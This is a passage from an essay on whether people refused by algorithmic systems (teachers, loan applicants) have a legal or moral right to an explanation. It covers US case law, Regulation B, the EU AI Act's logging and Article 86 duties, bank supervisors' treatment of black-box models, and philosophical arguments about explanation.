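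Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the case in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (May 2017). The US Constitution bars a government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but an appeals court decided that due process required a chance to run their own tests.

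Smith concluded that the teachers were in the same position. They had a general description of EVAAS and instructions for reading their reports, but "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district argued that the Constitution did not require it to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to stop using secret scores for such decisions, without disclosing the trade secrets.

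Smith defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching, because the district only had to show that the scores were a rational means to a legitimate goal, and governments may use "blunt tools". They also lost their claims that the system was too vague and that it violated their right to equal protection.

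The case is therefore about reproducibility, and it doesn't support PDPC's idea of documenting repeatability. SAS could have rerun its program and got −2.01 every time without helping the teachers. But if SAS had given their expert the program and the data, it might have met this complaint without explaining any score in plain words. The teachers could then have found calculation errors, though not the unfairness that worried many of them. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put those who taught English-language learners or high-achieving students at risk of lower scores, and a teacher could have good reason to object to such a score even after reproducing it exactly.

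Smith's ruling refused to throw out the due process claim before trial, but it was not a final judgment. The two sides settled that October. The teachers' union says in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. Other courts may also require less when a score isn't decisive. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computerised risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. These constitutional protections bind only public bodies, so they would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

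### Reasons for a refusal in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a private lender that turns down an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. Saying that she didn't reach the required score isn't enough, so the bank could not just send the applicant her score of 0.37 and a copy of the log.

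The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard gave these points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
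|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Job history | 14 | 20 | 19 |
| Income | 20 | 24 | 27 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces debt and job history, while the second produces debt and income. Both answers are legitimate, but the applicant might respond to them differently. A neural network has no separate points to compare, so the lender needs something like Shapley values, despite their problems. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so she could learn that the problem was her debt without learning how much of it to pay off.

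The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, once had guidance on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, lenders that used AI or machine learning still had to disclose the specific principal reasons for a decision. A second circular covered lenders' use of the sample forms for disclosing these reasons.

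The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. But the bureau did not say that its reading of the law had been wrong. Its *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents* (2025) describes a general policy of avoiding guidance, even where that guidance might advance a permissible reading of the law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that stopped giving reasons because of the withdrawal would be taking a serious legal risk, although it can no longer look to the bureau for advice on how to find them.

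US credit law requires records as well. Regulation B generally makes lenders keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling her the decision. If an applicant is refused in March and complains in September, the lender should still have her file, and an investigator could check whether it entered her income correctly. But the lender doesn't have to keep everything needed to rerun the decision.

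### Logs, oversight and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. These systems must record events automatically. The organisations that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

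Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates that now matter:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation in Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, human oversight and related duties for uses such as lending, hiring and benefits |
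| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Even when the logging duty applies, it doesn't guarantee that the bank can replay a decision. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act specifies their contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. If the bank kept its logs for only six months, it could delete the entry for a March refusal in September, just as the applicant complained. Banks may have to keep logs longer, because the Act treats the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

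The Act requires understanding as well as records. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. A loan officer who sees only a score of 0.37 would have trouble interpreting it correctly, even with a complete log.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the most useful provision for the applicant. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system. The person affected can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even if a person made the final decision.

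The 2026 amendments did not change Article 86. Everything in the Act that was not already in force or postponed began to apply on August 2 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the right now formally applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It isn't obvious who would win if the bank argued that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until then and the applicant replied that the Act's own list names credit scoring.

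A second provision could weaken the right for longer. A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A model that a bank put into service in 2026 and never redesigned could stay outside the Act, perhaps including Article 86, for as long as the bank used it. This gives banks a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged even if the mix of loan applicants has changed. It could also lead to disputes over whether refitting a model each year on new data counts as a significant design change.

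### What supervisors accept from black boxes

Unlike the applicant, banking supervisors need to know whether a bank can control the risks of a model that it doesn't fully understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites PDPC's framework and makes a similar proposal. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

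They suggest that supervisors could let banks use some complex models that fall short of the usual standards of explanation. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, it could fall only somewhat short, and supervisors would consider how risky its use was. The bank would also need safeguards, which might work like this:

| Safeguard | What the bank might do |
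|---|---|
| Repeatability and stability tests, some by outsiders | Let an independent firm rerun a fixed set of applications every month |
| Monitoring of outputs | Compare refusal rates each week, by group |
| Better data governance and human oversight | Check stated incomes, and have officers judge borderline cases |
| Circuit breaker | Stop the model automatically if refusals double in a day |
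| Readiness to withdraw the model | Keep a simpler model ready to take over |

This proposal is much stricter than PDPC's. Repeatability is only one of several safeguards, and the bank can't use any of them to justify a complex model that performs no better than a simple one. The black box in the heart-attack study would not qualify, because it beat the interpretable model by only a tenth of a percentage point. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want the tests to show that outputs "remain consistent under varying conditions", which rerunning an unchanged application on the same machine would not show.

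One proposal for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold is to limit the damage a wrong model can do. Banks hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, and a bank's own model may put these lower than the standard rules do. The international Basel III rules set a floor for the bank's figure at 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard figure is €100 million and the model produces €60 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million. For a model that nobody can explain, a supervisor might raise the floor to, say, 85%, so the bank would use €85 million. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the model to do this. There is no obvious equivalent for a person whom a model wrongly refuses.

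Existing rules vary widely on how well a bank must understand a supplier's model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use by a bank that doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information it can get.

In April 2026, US banking agencies loosened their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers how banks test, validate and monitor models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise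 a bank for not following it.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and changing quickly. It would therefore cover the bank's neural network but not a language model used to read the same applications. This leaves a gap where banks most need advice, because language models' results are among the hardest to explain and often the hardest to repeat. Credit law still entitles applicants to specific reasons when a bank uses a language model to refuse them. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these newer systems.

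In the bulletin, the agencies also rescinded a US handbook that covered whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook in their paper, published seven months earlier.

European medicines regulators took a much stricter approach in Annex 22, a draft on AI in medicines manufacture that the European Commission put out for consultation in July 2025. For critical uses, such as rejecting cracked vials, the draft allowed only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. This excluded generative AI from those uses.

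But the draft required explanation even for deterministic models. A factory testing a model had to record which features led to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable, and check that those features were appropriate. The model also had to perform at least as well as the process it replaced. These requirements catch different faults. If all the photographs of cracked vials came from one badly lit production line, a model could learn to reject dark pictures. It would give the same answer each time it was shown the same picture, and might do well in tests that used photographs from the same lines, but a heat map could show that it was relying on the background.

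### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Laws can change, and many don't cover every decision that matters. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in a 2022 article, *The Right to Explanation*, that people have a moral claim to explanations from institutions with power over their lives. She bases this on their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to plan how to get what they want from an institution and to hold it responsible when it makes a mistake or treats them unfairly. They can't do either well without knowing what rules it follows and how those rules produced a decision. Because this interest is important and explaining is usually a reasonable burden on institutions, she concludes that they ought to explain their decisions.

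On this view, the declined applicant has a complaint even if the bank's model is excellent. She may have no mistake to correct, but she still can't plan her next application, and an audit trail would not help her do that.

An auditor who reruns thousands of refusals is more likely to discover a biased model than an applicant with a letter explaining her own refusal. But the letter can help her plan her finances, which an audit can't do, and an audit protects her only if somebody chooses to investigate. The subpostmasters in the Horizon case had to rely on an organisation that didn't want to find faults in its own system.

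Her argument needs to account for the harm explanations can do, such as helping fraudsters or exposing trade secrets. These risks are reasons to limit what the bank discloses, and perhaps to let a regulator see the rest, as the court did in CK's case, but they don't justify telling an honest applicant nothing.

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues raised a different objection, that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can't describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and she may have made up her reasons afterwards without realising it. Society usually accepts an explanation based on her beliefs and goals, such as that she thought the applicant had too much debt to repay the loan. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should be explained at a similar level,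 and that demanding a full account of their inner workings is a double standard.

The objection is right about some demands, since it seems odd to make a bank describe every artificial neuron in its model when it doesn't have to describe its loan officers' neurons. But the laws discussed here mostly don't require that. The Court of Justice rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions as poor explanations, and asked for something closer to what a good official would tell a member of the public. Regulation B applies to human judgement as well as to scoring systems. When a person makes the decision, the stated reasons must relate to what that person actually considered.

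Europe still has a double standard, since the GDPR gives people information rights about automated decisions that they don't have about human ones. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. Two practical differences between software and people also support a higher standard. One model may decide for every applicant at many banks, so its bias can affect far more people than a loan officer's. Software can also meet a higher standard more easily. If an applicant asks what would have happened with 15% less debt, a loan officer can only guess, but a bank can rerun its model and find out.

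Holding people and software to the same standard would not help a bank that wants to offer records instead of reasons. If a loan officer refused the applicant and she asked why, she would not accept as a reason that he would refuse her again tomorrow and had written down the time and his manager's name. By the same standard, she has no cause to accept it for a model's decision.
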